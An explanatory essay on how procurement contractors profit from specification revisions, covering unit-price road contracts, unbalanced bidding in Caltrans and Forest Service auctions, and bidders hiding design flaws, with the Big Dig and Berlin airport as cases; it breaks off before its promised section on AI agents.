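# Profiting from specification revisions in procurement, and what it implies for delegated AI tasks

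## How procurement contracts are specified, awarded and changed

Procurement is the purchase of goods, services and construction work by governments and companies. For standard goods such as pencils, the buyer can describe the product in a line and take the lowest price. Roads, fighter jets and custom software are made to order, so the buyer must first write a specification, which describes what the contractor is to deliver. The price and the buyer's acceptance of the finished work both depend on it. The two sides usually sign before anyone knows exactly what the job requires and revise the specification later, and the contractor can profit from the revision. Later sections cover whether AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools on someone's behalf, have similar incentives.

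### One road contract, from plan to payment

Much of the evidence on revisions comes from road building. The contract below combines examples of practice at Caltrans, California's transportation department, from *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2007).

Caltrans wants to resurface two miles of highway. Its engineers draw up plans and a list of the items the job will need, with an estimated quantity for each: asphalt (25,000 tons), sidewalk (10,000 square yards) and rumble strips (50). Caltrans advertises both, and each interested contractor writes a unit price beside every item and submits a sealed bid. One contractor asks $25 for a ton of asphalt, $9 for a square yard of sidewalk and $5 for a rumble strip. Its bid wins because it has the lowest total at the estimated quantities, $715,250.

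The total determines who gets the job, but Caltrans pays for the quantities the contractor actually installs, which it requires its engineers on site to measure. If the road takes 26,752 tons of asphalt, the additional 1,752 tons add $43,800 at the bid price, without any negotiation.

Then the crew finds unstable ground under part of the old road. Repairing it means digging out those sections and adding gravel, which the original plans do not describe. Contracts for federally aided roads must provide for this situation, either in the state's own wording or in that of *Standardized changed condition clauses*, a section of the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Whichever side discovers the condition must notify the other in writing before disturbing the site. The engineer then investigates. If the ground differs materially from what the contract indicated, and this changes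 the cost or time of the work, the agency adjusts the contract but excludes anticipated profit. A contractor that fails to give written notice gets no adjustment in its favor.

The adjustment takes the form of a change order, a signed document that changes the work and, where needed, the price or the deadline. According to Caltrans' *Change Orders* (2024), a section of its construction manual, the resident engineer (the agency's engineer in charge of the job) usually initiates one, but the contractor may also request one. The manual ranks the ways of paying for changed work: bid prices first, then adjusted bid prices, then a newly agreed price, and last "force account", under which the agency pays for the labor, equipment and materials used. If the bid contains no suitable price for the digging and the gravel, the two sides have to agree on one. If they settle on $60,000, Caltrans pays $819,050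 in all, between 14 and 15 percent more than the winning bid, less any deduction for late or faulty work. The contractor may dispute a deduction for lateness by blaming the delay on the plans.

Revisions of this kind are routine. Jung, Kosmopoulou and colleagues (2016), in *Strategic Bidding and Contract Renegotiation*, collected records of all 312 construction projects that Vermont's transportation agency auctioned between May 2004 and December 2009. Of these, 256 (82 percent) had change orders. On those 256 projects, the winning bid averaged 97.7 percent of the engineer's cost estimate, and the final payment averaged 105.6 percent.

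### Who bears the cost of a surprise

The road contract above is a unit-price contract, in which the buyer pays a price per unit of each listed item for the quantity actually used. Economists call the bidding for such a contract a scaling auction. Bolotnyy and Vasserman (2023) report in *Scaling Auctions as Insurance* that most US government spending on highways and bridges goes through these auctions, and that Massachusetts and 40 other states use them.

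A fixed-price contract, also called a lump-sum contract, sets one total price for the specified work, and the contractor bears any cost overruns. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agency that agrees to pay $100 million for new cybersecurity software. If the contractor spends $90 million, it makes a $10 million profit, and if it spends more than $100 million, it loses money.

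Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee. *Types of Contracts*, Part 16 of the US Federal Acquisition Regulation, bans cost-plus contracts whose fee is a percentage of cost, under which a contractor would earn more by spending more.

The three contract types would divide unexpected costs on the resurfacing job as follows, assuming the contract has a clause on site conditions and none tying the price to the market price of asphalt.

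| Surprise | Fixed-price | Unit-price | Cost-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt costs more per ton than the contractor expected | Contractor | Contractor | Buyer |
| The road as specified takes more tons than the engineers estimated | Contractor | Buyer, at the bid price per ton | Buyer |
| The ground is unstable and the specification has to change | Buyer, through a change order | Buyer, through a change order | Buyer, as reimbursed cost |

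The bottom row matters most here because a fixed price covers only the specified work. *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2003) points out that US courts recognize a fixed-price contractor's right to compensation when the plans and specifications change. The contractor will not do more than the contract requires without being paid for it. A lot of money can therefore depend on whether a surprise counts as a cost of the specified work or as a change to it. The buyer tends to blame poor workmanship, while the contractor tends to blame poor plans. The clause on site conditions settles part of this argument in advance, and contractors wanted it. According to the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), their organizations had long maintained that contractors should not have to carry the risk of unexpected ground.

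### Why specifications are incomplete

An incomplete contract does not say what happens in every situation that may arise. Hart (2017) observes in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, that real contracts are ambiguous, poorly worded and silent on important things, as lawyers have long known. Contracts are incomplete partly because the buyer has to pay for a comprehensive design, a cost that Bajari and Tadelis (2001) model in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis write this cost as d(τ, T), where τ is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the plans cover whatever happens, and T is the complexity of the project. The cost rises with both, and each further gain in τ costs more on a complex project than on a simple one. A sensible buyer therefore stops adding detail when it would cost more than it would save, and accepts a probability of 1 − τ that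 the plans will not cover what happens.

The same model yields a rule for choosing between contract types. A contractor on a fixed price has a reason to economize, so the work costs less: c(fixed) is below c(cost-plus). But when the plans fail, a fixed-price contract needs renegotiation, and haggling eats into the value that the buyer gets from the project: v(fixed) is below v(cost-plus). For a given set of plans, the fixed price is the better choice when

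c(cost-plus) − c(fixed) > (1 − τ) × [v(cost-plus) − v(fixed)].

When plans are nearly complete, the right-hand side is close to zero and a fixed-price contract is the better choice. It may well be the worse choice when a complicated job has only sketchy plans. *Types of Contracts* nevertheless makes fixed-price contracts the default in US federal procurement. An executive order of April 30, 2026 also requires agency heads to approve a written justification for most large contracts of other types. The threshold is $10 million at most agencies and $100 million at the Department of Defense, and research and development contracts are exempt. If the model is right, the order will push some complex work into fixed-price contracts, under which changes cause the most friction.

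Spending on design cannot prevent every change, because some facts emerge only during the work. For example, nobody can see all of the ground under a road until a crew opens it up. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis cite a review of six earlier studies in which the most common sources of change were defective plans, changes in scope and site conditions that differed from the reports.

Buyers also learn more about what they want after signing a contract. In Hart's example, a power plant signs a long-term contract for coal and needs the coal to be pure. Coal can contain many impurities, and the plant cannot tell at the outset which will matter. Ten years later, ash turns out to matter, but the contract does not mention it, so the mine may be within its rights to deliver coal that is high in ash.

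### Changes in quantity, changes in scope and index adjustments

In the road contract, the additional asphalt was a change in quantity, meaning more of an item that already had a price. The gravel was a change in scope, which alters the description of the work. Many contracts also provide for a price adjustment tied to an index, where the payment changes with a published market price but the work stays the same. Kansas adopted one for paving contracts in 2006. According to Howell (2016), the state took on the risk of changing oil prices because it believed that volatile prices were leading contractors to bid more than necessary.

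In Vermont, 87 percent of the projects with change orders had new items added and 72 percent had quantities increased. Forty-one projects had index adjustments, which followed the price of oil.

The three kinds of change differ in when the price is set and who influences it. Neither side controls an index. For a change in quantity, the contractor set its price before the award, while competing with other bidders, so it gains mainly if it foresaw the change. For a change in scope, the parties often have to set a price after the award, when the contractor no longer faces competing bids.

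The federal clauses also allow a price adjustment when the quantity of a major item of work exceeds 125 percent of the original quantity or falls below 75 percent. If the resurfacing job used 35,000 tons of asphalt, the first 31,250 tons would stay at the bid price and only the price of the remaining 3,750 could be adjusted.

Changes in scope are also limited, because otherwise an agency could avoid new auctions by adding work to signed contracts. Caltrans tells its staff to ask, among other things, whether the contractor could finish the original project without the proposed change. If so, that suggests the new work belongs in a separate contract. Some courts apply a similar test for what the National Academies Press calls a "cardinal change", based on the size of the change and its effect on the whole project.

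### Lock-in and hold-up

Before the award, the buyer can choose among bidders (Vermont's contracts drew 3.35 on average). Afterwards, one contractor has crews and machines on a torn-up road, and replacing it would mean a new round of bidding, a new start and a delay. Changing contractor has become expensive, a situation known as lock-in. Williamson (2009), in his Nobel lecture *Transaction Cost Economics*, describes the shift as one from competition among large numbers to an exchange between small numbers. He attributes it to investments that lose much of their value in any other use.

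Hold-up means using the other side's sunk investment to obtain better terms afterwards. Williamson argues that an incomplete contract protects such an investment poorly. He accepts that most people do what they said they would do most of the time, but says that when something unforeseen happens and the stakes are high, a party may stop cooperating if its partner cannot easily leave. In Hart's example, a power plant built next to a coal mine would have to pay much more for coal from anywhere else, so the mine can charge it a high price for switching to coal with less ash.

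Hart's own contribution was to ask who has the right to decide what a contract leaves out. The mine's owner decides what to dig. On a federally aided road, the buyer formally has the stronger position, since the engineer may order changes at any time and the contractor has agreed to carry them out. If the two cannot agree on a price for work that has changed significantly in character, the engineer sets one that he or she considers fair. But in practice the two sides mostly bargain, because imposing a price is unpleasant and slow. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis note that using similar powers in private building contracts is likely to spoil the working relationship and brings much extra paperwork. The engineer may also need the contractor's figures to judge what the work should cost, and the Caltrans manual has staff consider beforehand whether the contractor will supply them in time.

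### Four ways to profit from a revision

Many revisions are innocent, and some leave the buyer better off. The unstable ground was really there, and a road laid over it would have failed. Contractors also suggest improvements of their own. Caltrans has a procedure for "value engineering" proposals, in which a contractor offers a cheaper way to the same result, and it uses change orders to put them into effect. Where a contractor does set out to gain from a revision, it has four ways of doing so, and it can combine them:

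- It can forecast the revision and set its bid prices so that the change, when it comes, pays well.
- It can hide the need for a revision, as when a bidder spots a flaw in the design and keeps quiet until it has the contract, the case that Herweg and Schmidt (2020), in *Procurement with Unforeseen Contingencies*, analyze.
- It can bargain over the price of a revision that both sides agree is necessary, knowing that the buyer is locked in.
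- It can influence what the buyer decides to change, for instance by recommending additional work that the buyer is in no position to assess.

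## Bidding high on items expected to grow

A unit-price contract pays for measured quantities, not estimated ones. A contractor that can forecast the measured quantities better than the buyer did can therefore raise its payment without raising its bid. It puts high unit prices on the items it expects to grow and low unit prices on the items it expects to shrink. This is called an unbalanced or skewed bid.

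### Choosing the prices

Bajari and colleagues use the resurfacing job, with its winning bid of $715,250, as an example. After studying the plans, the contractor expects the road to need 30,000 tons of asphalt instead of 25,000, and 7,000 square yards of sidewalk instead of 10,000. At its original prices, it would expect a payment of $813,250. If it raises the price of asphalt to $26.60 and cuts the price of sidewalk to $5, its total bid and chance of winning stay the same, but the expected payment rises to $833,250. (Their 2007 draft overstates both payments by $500.) The additional $20,000 is all profit, because the work and its cost have not changed.

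| | Official estimate | Contractor's forecast | Forecast ÷ estimate | Original price | Unbalanced price | Everything on asphalt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt (tons) | 25,000 | 30,000 | 1.2 | $25.00 | $26.60 | $28.61 |
| Sidewalk (square yards) | 10,000 | 7,000 | 0.7 | $9.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| Rumble strips | 50 | 50 | 1.0 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| Total bid | | | | $715,250 | $715,250 | $715,250 |
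| Expected payment | | | | $813,250 | $833,250 | $858,300 |

The last column follows from the general form of the problem. Let b be the unit price of an item, e the official estimate of its quantity and a the quantity the bidder expects. Once the bidder has settled on a total bid B, it chooses the unit prices to

maximize Σ b × a, subject to Σ b × e = B, with no price below zero.

Now let m = b × e, the part of the total bid that the bidder assigns to an item. The expected payment becomes

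Σ m × (a ÷ e), where the m's add up to B.

The contractor is paid $1.20 for each dollar of the bid it assigns to asphalt and 70 cents for each dollar it assigns to sidewalk, so it gains 50 cents for each dollar it moves from sidewalk to asphalt. The change to $26.60 and $5 moves $40,000, which produces the $20,000 gain.

Each additional dollar shifted to asphalt gains the contractor as much as the one before. A risk-neutral bidder (one that cares only about its expected profit) therefore puts its whole bid on the item with the highest ratio of expected to estimated quantity. In this example, it bids $28.61 a ton for asphalt and zero for everything else, and its expected payment is 1.2 times the bid. It would still price everything else at zero if it expected asphalt to overrun by only 1 percent and everything else to match the estimates.

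The forecast also helps the contractor win. A contractor willing to do the job for $813,250 can put its whole price on the asphalt item and bid only $677,708, which undercuts an equally efficient rival that trusts the official quantities. But if the rivals have made the same forecast, they will cut their bids too, and the lower prices will return most of the money to the buyer. The buyer's loss from an unbalanced bid therefore depends on how many bidders saw the error.

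### What timber buyers did

It is hard to tell from bids alone whether a high price reflects a forecast or a high cost. Athey and Levin (2001), in *Information and Competition in U.S. Forest Service Timber Auctions*, solved this problem by matching bids from 1976 to 1990 with records of the trees the winners later removed.

In these auctions, the bidders were buying timber. The Forest Service surveyed a tract and published an estimated volume for each species. Bidders usually did their own survey as well, then offered a price for each species. The bid with the highest total at the Forest Service's volumes won, and the winner paid its bid prices for the timber it actually removed. Because bidders were paying rather than being paid, they had an incentive to bid high on the species that the Forest Service had overestimated, the opposite of the incentive in road building.

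Suppose the official estimate is half Douglas fir and half western hemlock, but a bidder's survey indicates 60 percent fir. The bidder could offer $100 for each species, or $50 for fir and $150 for hemlock. Both bids average $100 at the official volumes, but the bidder expects to pay an average of $100 under the even bid and $90 under the skewed one. If it expects 65 percent fir, the expected average under the skewed bid falls to $85.

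Real bids could be far more lopsided. GAO's *Skewed Bidding Presents Costly Problems for the Forest Service Timber Sales Program* (1983), a report from the US Congress's audit office, describes the Badger Mountain sale in California. The winner bid $1,770.50 per thousand board feet for incense-cedar, which the Forest Service had appraised at $73.63, and the legal minimum for everything else. Cedar was about 6 percent of the estimated volume. The bid beat the runner-up's by $1,406 on a total of $2.64 million. The winner then removed 13 percent less cedar than estimated, and more pine and fir, and paid $327,000 less than the runner-up would have paid for the same timber.

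Bidders may well have expected this error, since the Forest Service overestimated the cedar in 16 of 18 sales that GAO checked in the same forest. Anyone could exploit a known bias without surveying the tract. Athey and Levin therefore controlled for the species, forest, year and other public facts about each sale. Bids were still skewed in line with the Forest Service's errors, so bidders must have had information of their own.

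The main sample consists of 697 oral auctions in Oregon and Washington in which two species each made up at least a quarter of the timber. The official estimate of the mix was off by more than five percentage points in 45 percent of them. Winners tilted their prices toward the overestimated species in 58 percent of the sales, slightly better than chance. Where the official estimate was nearly right, large tilts favored the overestimated species in 87 sales and the underestimated one in 82. Where it was off by more than 2.5 points, large tilts favored the overestimated species in 233 sales and the underestimated one in 138. The tilt also grew by roughly $3.50 per thousand board feet for each additional percentage point of error, compared with an average winning bid of $125.

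Athey and Levin then compared bidders within the same auction. In theory, the bidder whose forecast differs most from the official estimate expects the largest discount and can afford to bid the most. The data fit this prediction. In auctions where the legal minimums did not constrain any of the top four bids, the winner's skew averaged $78 per thousand board feet, and the fourth-ranked bidder's was about $40 smaller. The top two bidders skewed in the right direction 58 percent of the time, while the fourth-ranked bidder did so 50 percent of the time, no better than chance.

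In 63 sealed-bid sales in California, the winner again skewed its bid the most but was no more accurate than the losers. That makes sense if bidders in an oral auction learn from the prices others call out.

Their last finding is about who gained from the official errors. When the error was five points larger, the winning bid was about $3.22 higher per thousand board feet, and the gap between bid and payment was about $4 wider. Yet the Forest Service received only about 76 cents less, and Athey and Levin could not distinguish that loss from zero. They conclude that competition removed most of the rent (the profit beyond what a bidder needed to take the contract), though I would make a weaker claim.

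The standard error is about twice the estimated loss, so a loss of $3.70, nearly the whole gap, would also fit the data. A fuller model in their 1999 working paper gave an estimated loss of similar size that was statistically different from zero.

In the average sale, the winner paid $36,486 (about 9 percent) less than it had bid. Of that, $27,151 arose because winners removed less timber in total than the Forest Service had estimated. Skewing accounts for the other $9,335, around 2 percent of the average bid.

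GAO took a harsher view of the cost. It examined 119 completed sales with skewed winning bids and calculated what the best losing bid would have brought in for the same timber. In 33 sales, the losing bid would have brought in a total of $2.9 million more. In nine, the skewed bid brought in a total of $930,000 more, because the high-priced species turned out to be more plentiful than expected. GAO could not establish an effect in the other 77, and put the net loss at $1.9 million. Athey and Levin's similar calculation for their own sample gave 1.7 percent of revenue, but they doubt that the Forest Service could have collected it, because the calculation takes the losing bids as given and everyone would have bid differently under different rules.

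### Why most bidders stop short of the extreme

A risk-neutral bidder would skew its bid as far as the rules allow. In timber sales, this meant offering the minimum price on every species but one. GAO found that winning bidders did this in 755 of 3,577 sales (21 percent) in the western regions in fiscal years 1980 and 1981. In Athey and Levin's sample of two-species sales, the minimum prices constrained bids in about 42 percent of cases. Most winners still bid above the minimum on more than one species.

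Bajari and colleagues examined 1,938 bids on 414 California paving contracts from 1999 and 2000, and found that unit prices of zero were very uncommon and the skew was slight. Where an item overran by 10 percent, its unit price was only about a quarter of one percent higher. At that rate, the 20 percent overrun in the example would add less than 15 cents to the price of a ton of asphalt, not $1.60. The estimate might be too low because contractors cannot price in overruns they do not foresee, but it hardly changed when the analysis allowed for this. The effect is also small compared with the 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid that Bajari and colleagues attribute to adaptation costs, such as disruption and disputes.

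Poor forecasts alone cannot explain the restraint, since a risk-neutral bidder would skew its bid as far as possible for the slightest advantage. Athey and Levin attribute it to risk aversion. A bidder that earns the same margin on every item is protected if the mix turns out differently, and skewing gives up that protection. Suppose the road contractor puts its whole bid on asphalt and prices the sidewalk at zero, and the job then takes 22,000 tons of asphalt and 12,000 square yards of sidewalk. It receives $629,420, when its original prices would have brought in $658,250.

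People in the timber industry whom Athey and Levin interviewed gave no reason for moderate skews other than risk aversion. Boise-Cascade, a large conglomerate that could presumably absorb more risk, skewed more aggressively than most, although firm size made no consistent difference overall. Bolotnyy and Vasserman also infer risk aversion from bids in Massachusetts, which has never imposed a significant penalty for near-zero prices.

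Bajari and colleagues spoke to highway contractors and came to think that the rules matter more. Caltrans can reject a highly unbalanced bid as irregular, and it can check the price of each item against its records of past prices. The lowest bidder did not get the job in 4 percent of contracts, and industry sources told the researchers that unbalanced bids were the most likely reason. This is weak evidence, because low bidders also lose contracts after admitting a mistake or failing to qualify. Their statistical model doesn't test the explanation either, because it assumes a penalty steep enough to rule out prices of zero.

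Federal rules are more tolerant than an outright ban. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Contract Procedures* (1991) defines two kinds of unbalanced bid for federally aided roads:

- A bid is mathematically unbalanced if its prices do not reflect reasonable costs plus a proportionate share of profit and overhead.
- It is materially unbalanced if there is also reasonable doubt that accepting it will lead to the lowest final cost to the government.

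The award rule, as published on the legal website FindLaw, requires the state to evaluate obvious unbalancing and justify its decision in writing, but allows it to accept a bid that is only mathematically unbalanced. Odd prices can have fairly innocent reasons, such as "front loading", which a State of Oregon manual mentions, where the contractor overprices early work to get its money sooner. It is hard for the agency to see that a bet on quantities could raise the final cost, because the lowest bid looks cheapest unless the agency doubts its own estimates.

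Caltrans uses a 25 percent threshold for adjusting prices, as the federal clauses do, which also leaves gaps. In the example, asphalt overruns by 20 percent, so the contractor keeps its $26.60 on every ton. Sidewalk falls by 30 percent, but Caltrans adjusts the price after a decrease only if the contractor asks in writing, according to *Chapter 3*, the part of its construction manual that covers payment. The contractor therefore keeps the entire $20,000 gain. The rule does limit larger bets, and Bajari and colleagues report that Caltrans may also insist on renegotiating after smaller overruns if a price is far from the agency's estimate.

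The Forest Service tried several remedies, including letting bidders offer more than the minimum price only on species that made up over 10 percent of the volume. GAO found that this would have done little, because most of the losses it had identified came from species above that threshold. According to GAO, the Forest Service issued national regulations in July 1988. In 1993 it capped the skew directly by limiting the ratio of a bidder's price to the minimum price for any one species to twice the same ratio for the whole sale. At Badger Mountain, such a cap would have limited the winner's cedar price to about $334 instead of $1,770.50.

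The timber sales before 1993 are better evidence for risk aversion, because the rules were looser and most winners still held back. The evidence is imperfect, though, because the Forest Service watched heavily skewed sales more closely. In California's road contracts, risk aversion and the rules both discourage skewed bids, and the bids do not show how much each contributes.

### Forecasting a quantity and influencing it

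The road contractor in the example profits only from its forecast. It did not cause the engineers to underestimate the asphalt. It also does not need to hide the overrun after the award, because Caltrans measures the additional tons itself and owes $26.60 for each one even if it discovers its error the day after signing. Anyone who compares the contractor's prices with the usual ones can get a hint of the forecast.

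But once the prices are skewed, the contractor has a reason to influence the quantities. Forest Service staff told GAO that loggers had felled high-priced cedars across other downed trees, which can break the wood and make it unsaleable, and had left small cedar logs in piles of debris. In another sale, the buyer had cut over 94 percent of the timber but left about two-thirds of the cedar standing, worth about $600,000 at its bid price. The buyer blamed a poor timber market. One forest supervisor had every sugar pine mapped, painted and numbered in a sale where the buyer had offered $4,100 for sugar pine that generally sold for about $200.

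Such conduct could in principle produce the pattern that Athey and Levin found, since a winner that destroys high-priced trees makes the official estimate look too high. But the runner-up, which cut no trees, skewed its bid in the right direction as often as the winner did, so forecasting more plausibly explains most of the pattern.

An unbalanced bid also works only for items on the buyer's list. A contractor that foresaw the unstable ground under the old road could not have bid high on the gravel, because it had no unit price to raise.

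## Withholding known design flaws until the contract is won

A contractor that spots a problem missing from the buyer's list can still profit from it by saying nothing, winning the contract and then proposing a change. Herweg and Schmidt (2018) report in *Bayesian Implementation and Rent Extraction in a Multi-Dimensional Procurement Problem* that the construction industry calls this "opportunistic bidding" or "bid your claims". Their main paper on the subject, *Procurement with Unforeseen Contingencies*, explains why a bidder would keep quiet even when speaking up would make the project cheaper.

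### What a hidden flaw costs

In the model of Herweg and Schmidt, a buyer publishes a design and two sellers compete to build it. The design may have a flaw that the buyer has overlooked. The sellers are the experts, so either of them may notice the flaw, and nobody else can tell whether it has. Events then run in this order:

1. The buyer may ask both sellers whether they have found anything wrong. If one of them reports the flaw, the buyer corrects the design.
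2. The sellers submit sealed bids, and the lower bid wins.
3. If the winner knows of a flaw that nobody has reported, it can reveal the flaw now and renegotiate the contract.
4. The winner completes the project. Any remaining flaw comes to light, and the buyer bears the loss.

The buyer loses Δv if the flaw stays in the finished project. Fixing it before the award costs Δc. Fixing it afterwards costs Δc + Δx, because by then the buyer has signed other contracts based on the old design, and because the two sides may quarrel over who is to blame. The model assumes that even a late fix is worth making, so Δv is greater than Δc + Δx. The gain from a late fix is

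S = Δv − Δc − Δx,

and the buyer and the contractor divide it according to their bargaining power.

Suppose Δv is 100, Δc is 20 and Δx is 30, all in thousands of dollars, and the two sides split the gain equally. A late fix costs 50 and saves the buyer a loss of 100, so S is 50 and each side gets 25. If the contractor makes the fix and bears its whole cost, the buyer pays 75, of which 25 is profit. The buyer agrees because paying 75 is better than losing 100. But an early fix would have cost the buyer only 20. Of the additional 55, the contractor keeps 25 and the other 30 is waste.

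If the buyer bargains better and gets four-fifths of the gain, it pays only 60 and the contractor makes 10. The contractor still profits from hiding the flaw, and the waste is still 30.

The buyer would also pay 75 if the contractor had honestly discovered the flaw after the award. The contractor would get its 25 either way, because that comes from bargaining with a locked-in buyer. The contractor's silence adds the 30, because a contractor that honestly discovers the flaw late never had the chance to propose a cheaper fix.

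### Why a seller cannot sell the information first

Both sides could do better with a deal before the award. If the buyer paid the seller 40 for pointing out the flaw and spent 20 on fixing it, the buyer's cost would be 60 instead of 75, and the seller would make 40 instead of 25.

Anyone can claim to have found a flaw, so a sensible buyer will want proof before it pays. The seller can prove the claim only by pointing out the flaw, and the buyer can then correct the drawings, send them to every bidder and pay the seller nothing. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox, and Herweg and Schmidt credit the classic discussion to Kenneth Arrow in 1962.

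After the award, the contractor can safely reveal the flaws it knows about, because the buyer is locked in and has to renegotiate to change the drawings.

Asking the bidders directly does not help. The buyer can check a flaw a seller reports, but it cannot check a seller's claim to have found none. A seller that reports the flaw gains nothing over its rival, while one that hides it may earn 25 later. To encourage reporting, the buyer would have to promise in advance to pay for flaws it cannot yet name, which is the idea behind the reward Herweg and Schmidt propose.

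The buyer could also try to remove the temptation by promising never to change the contract. If bidders believed the promise, hiding a flaw would earn them nothing. But when a flaw turns up, both sides gain from fixing it, so they can always agree to a new contract. Keeping the promise would also be very costly when nobody could have seen the flaw earlier.

### When both sellers know

Competition can take away the contractor's profit without removing the waste. Suppose each seller can build the original design for 1,000. Herweg and Schmidt assume a second-price auction, in which the lowest bidder wins but receives the amount of the second-lowest bid. Each seller then does best by bidding its own cost minus anything it expects to earn from renegotiating. A seller that knows about the flaw bids 975, and a seller unaware of it bids 1,000.

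| | Price set in the auction | Later payment for the fix | Buyer's total cost | Winner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A seller reports the flaw before the award | 1,020 | 0 | 1,020 | 0 |
| One seller knows and keeps quiet | 1,000 | 75 | 1,075 | 25 |
| Both sellers know and keep quiet | 975 | 75 | 1,050 | 0 |

When both sellers know about the flaw, each cuts its bid by the 25 it hopes to make later, so the buyer gets that money back through the lower price. The buyer still pays 30 more than it would have if someone had disclosed the flaw. A contractor with an ordinary profit may still have hidden a flaw, because competing with rivals who hid the same one can remove the extra profit.

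The table also indicates how hard bidders will look for flaws. Studying plans takes engineers' time, and a seller gains from finding a flaw only if its rival misses it. If the rival has a 50% chance of missing it, finding the flaw is worth 12.5 to the seller on average, though an early fix could save the buyer 80. Herweg and Schmidt extend their model to sellers that must pay to search, and find that rewarding disclosure alone is not enough to make them search efficiently.

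### Three kinds of inefficiency

When sellers' costs differ, as they usually do, a hidden flaw can also affect who wins the contract and whether anyone fixes the design. Suppose only one seller knows about the flaw, and its rival can build the original design for 1,000.

- **Inefficient renegotiation.** If the informed seller wins, it reveals the flaw late and the fix wastes 30.
- **Inefficient production.** If the informed seller's cost is 1,010, it bids 985 and beats its cheaper rival. Building the project then costs 10 more than necessary, on top of the 30.
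- **Inefficient design.** If the informed seller's cost is 1,040, it bids 1,015 and loses. The winner does not know about the flaw and the loser has no reason to mention it, so the buyer loses 100 when a fix costing 20 was available.

How often each one occurs depends on how likely sellers are to notice flaws and how much their costs vary. Suppose each of two sellers has a 50% chance of noticing a given flaw, independently of the other, and each seller's cost is equally likely to be anything between 950 and 1,050. By Herweg and Schmidt's formulas, neither seller would notice the flaw in 25 out of 100 flawed designs. In about 61, the winner would know about it and the fix would come late, and in 11 of those the more expensive seller would do the work. In the remaining 14, only the losing bidder would know about the flaw, and the buyer would be left with it. Those 14 would not appear in the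 contract's change orders, so a count of change orders would understate the harm.

In the model, a seller that sees how to improve a sound design has the same reason to withhold the idea until it has the contract as a seller that sees a flaw.

### Boston's Big Dig

Herweg and Schmidt's main example is the Big Dig, the project that replaced an elevated highway through central Boston with tunnels. Its cost rose from $10.8 billion to more than $14 billion, according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts. Lewis and Murphy (2003) examined 12,000 changes to the project's contracts for the Boston Globe investigation *Artery errors cost more than $1b*. They counted $1.6 billion in unplanned construction costs and traced about $1.1 billion of that to deficient designs, with $357 million spent on site conditions that differed from the drawings and $737 million on work connected with incomplete designs.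 The state had paid contractors extra because of design flaws more than 3,200 times.

Bechtel/Parsons Brinckerhoff, the joint venture that managed the project, disputed nearly all of this. Bechtel argued that specialist firms, not the manager, were responsible for the final designs. The Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General sided with the newspaper in its *Analysis of Bechtel/Parsons Brinckerhoff's Reply to The Boston Globe's Investigative News Series* (2003). It tied at least $1.07 billion to incomplete designs or unplanned site conditions, and noted that the contract required the manager to accept or reject the designers' work.

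The $1.1 billion is still a rough figure for design flaws. The manager's breakdown of the overruns includes $321 million for changes in scope, $263 million for design development and $152 million for schedule adjustments. These total $736 million, almost exactly the Globe's figure for incomplete designs, so the Globe's total probably includes some cases where the state changed its mind about what it wanted.

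One tunnel contract looks a lot like the model. The contractor Jay M. Cashman won it with a bid of $218 million, 16 percent below the manager's July 1997 estimate of about $260 million. By early 2003 changes had added $128 million, bringing the price to $346 million.

But Lewis and Murphy conclude that the bid was low because Cashman never had the chance to price large parts of the job. In the eight weeks before the bids were due, designers redrew the plans nine times, and bidders received the last drawings five days before the award. After the award, the manager sent Cashman 16 more packets, some with hundreds of new drawings. Cashman sent 1,800 written requests for clarification. Its crews ran into a nine-foot-wide sewer main that the plans did not mention, and bedrock about five feet higher than the plans showed.

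In a 1999 letter, Cashman's project director wrote that the plans had been at most 65 percent complete at bidding. The letter is weak evidence of innocence, because a contractor that had hidden a flaw would also blame the plans. The manager replied that Cashman had ample time to study the documents before bidding and was building a case for a claim. Even if true, this shows only that Cashman could have found some of the problems, not that it did.

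Some flaws on the project should have been easy to see. The preliminary drawings, finished in October 1994, showed open ground for utility lines where construction of a 19,600-seat arena had begun the year before. A bidder who walked the site with the drawings would almost certainly have noticed the conflict, but that does not establish that any bidder did.

The best evidence of a known flaw concerns the manager, the state's own adviser, rather than the contractor, Cashman. According to Lewis and Murphy, Boston's transit agency warned the manager in December 1994 that its plan to demolish a ramp would cause the ramp and a rail line to collapse, but the manager kept the plan. Three years later it ordered a support system, and Cashman received another $250,000 for the work. The manager attributes that cost to conditions found on site.

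The Big Dig shows that incomplete designs can be extremely expensive and that large changes can follow a low bid, but it is not evidence that bidders concealed anything. Herweg and Schmidt list other causes of the overruns, including geology, new regulations, changing demands, incompetence and corruption, and say that the causes are often hard to separate.

### The Berlin escalators

Berlin's new airport opened in October 2020, more than eight years late (Meyer 2020, *More than 8 years behind schedule, Berlin's new airport opens today*). One of its lesser problems was a set of escalators. Herweg and Schmidt, relying on a 2015 newspaper report, say that the plans made them two feet too short and that the construction company pointed this out after winning the contract, then offered to fix the problem at a steep price. The airport company refused to pay and accused the contractor of deliberately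 withholding the information. The contractor then built the escalators as planned, and a three-step staircase had to make up the difference.

Other accounts confirm the flaw but not the motive. A Bundestag paper cites press reports from November 2013 that the escalators between the station and the terminal plaza were a few steps too short. Berliner Zeitung's *These are BER's seven most-embarassing fails* describes the dispute as lasting for years and being between the airport and Deutsche Bahn, the national railway. There may have been two disputes, or one of the accounts may name the wrong parties.

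In Herweg and Schmidt's account, a contractor raised a specific flaw after the award and asked for a lot of money to fix it. This timing fits the model better than anything in the Big Dig, but it is unclear when the contractor first noticed the flaw. The only evidence that it noticed before the award is the buyer's accusation, and the buyer had an obvious interest in blaming someone else for its own faulty plans.

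The outcome also departs from the model, in which the two sides always reach a deal. The airport may have been reasonable to refuse. If three steps were a tolerable substitute, living with the flaw was better for the airport than paying for a full correction, and the contractor may have asked for too much. A buyer with many contracts still to manage might also refuse one overpriced change to discourage the next, though here passengers with heavy luggage bore the inconvenience.

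### Telling silence from ignorance

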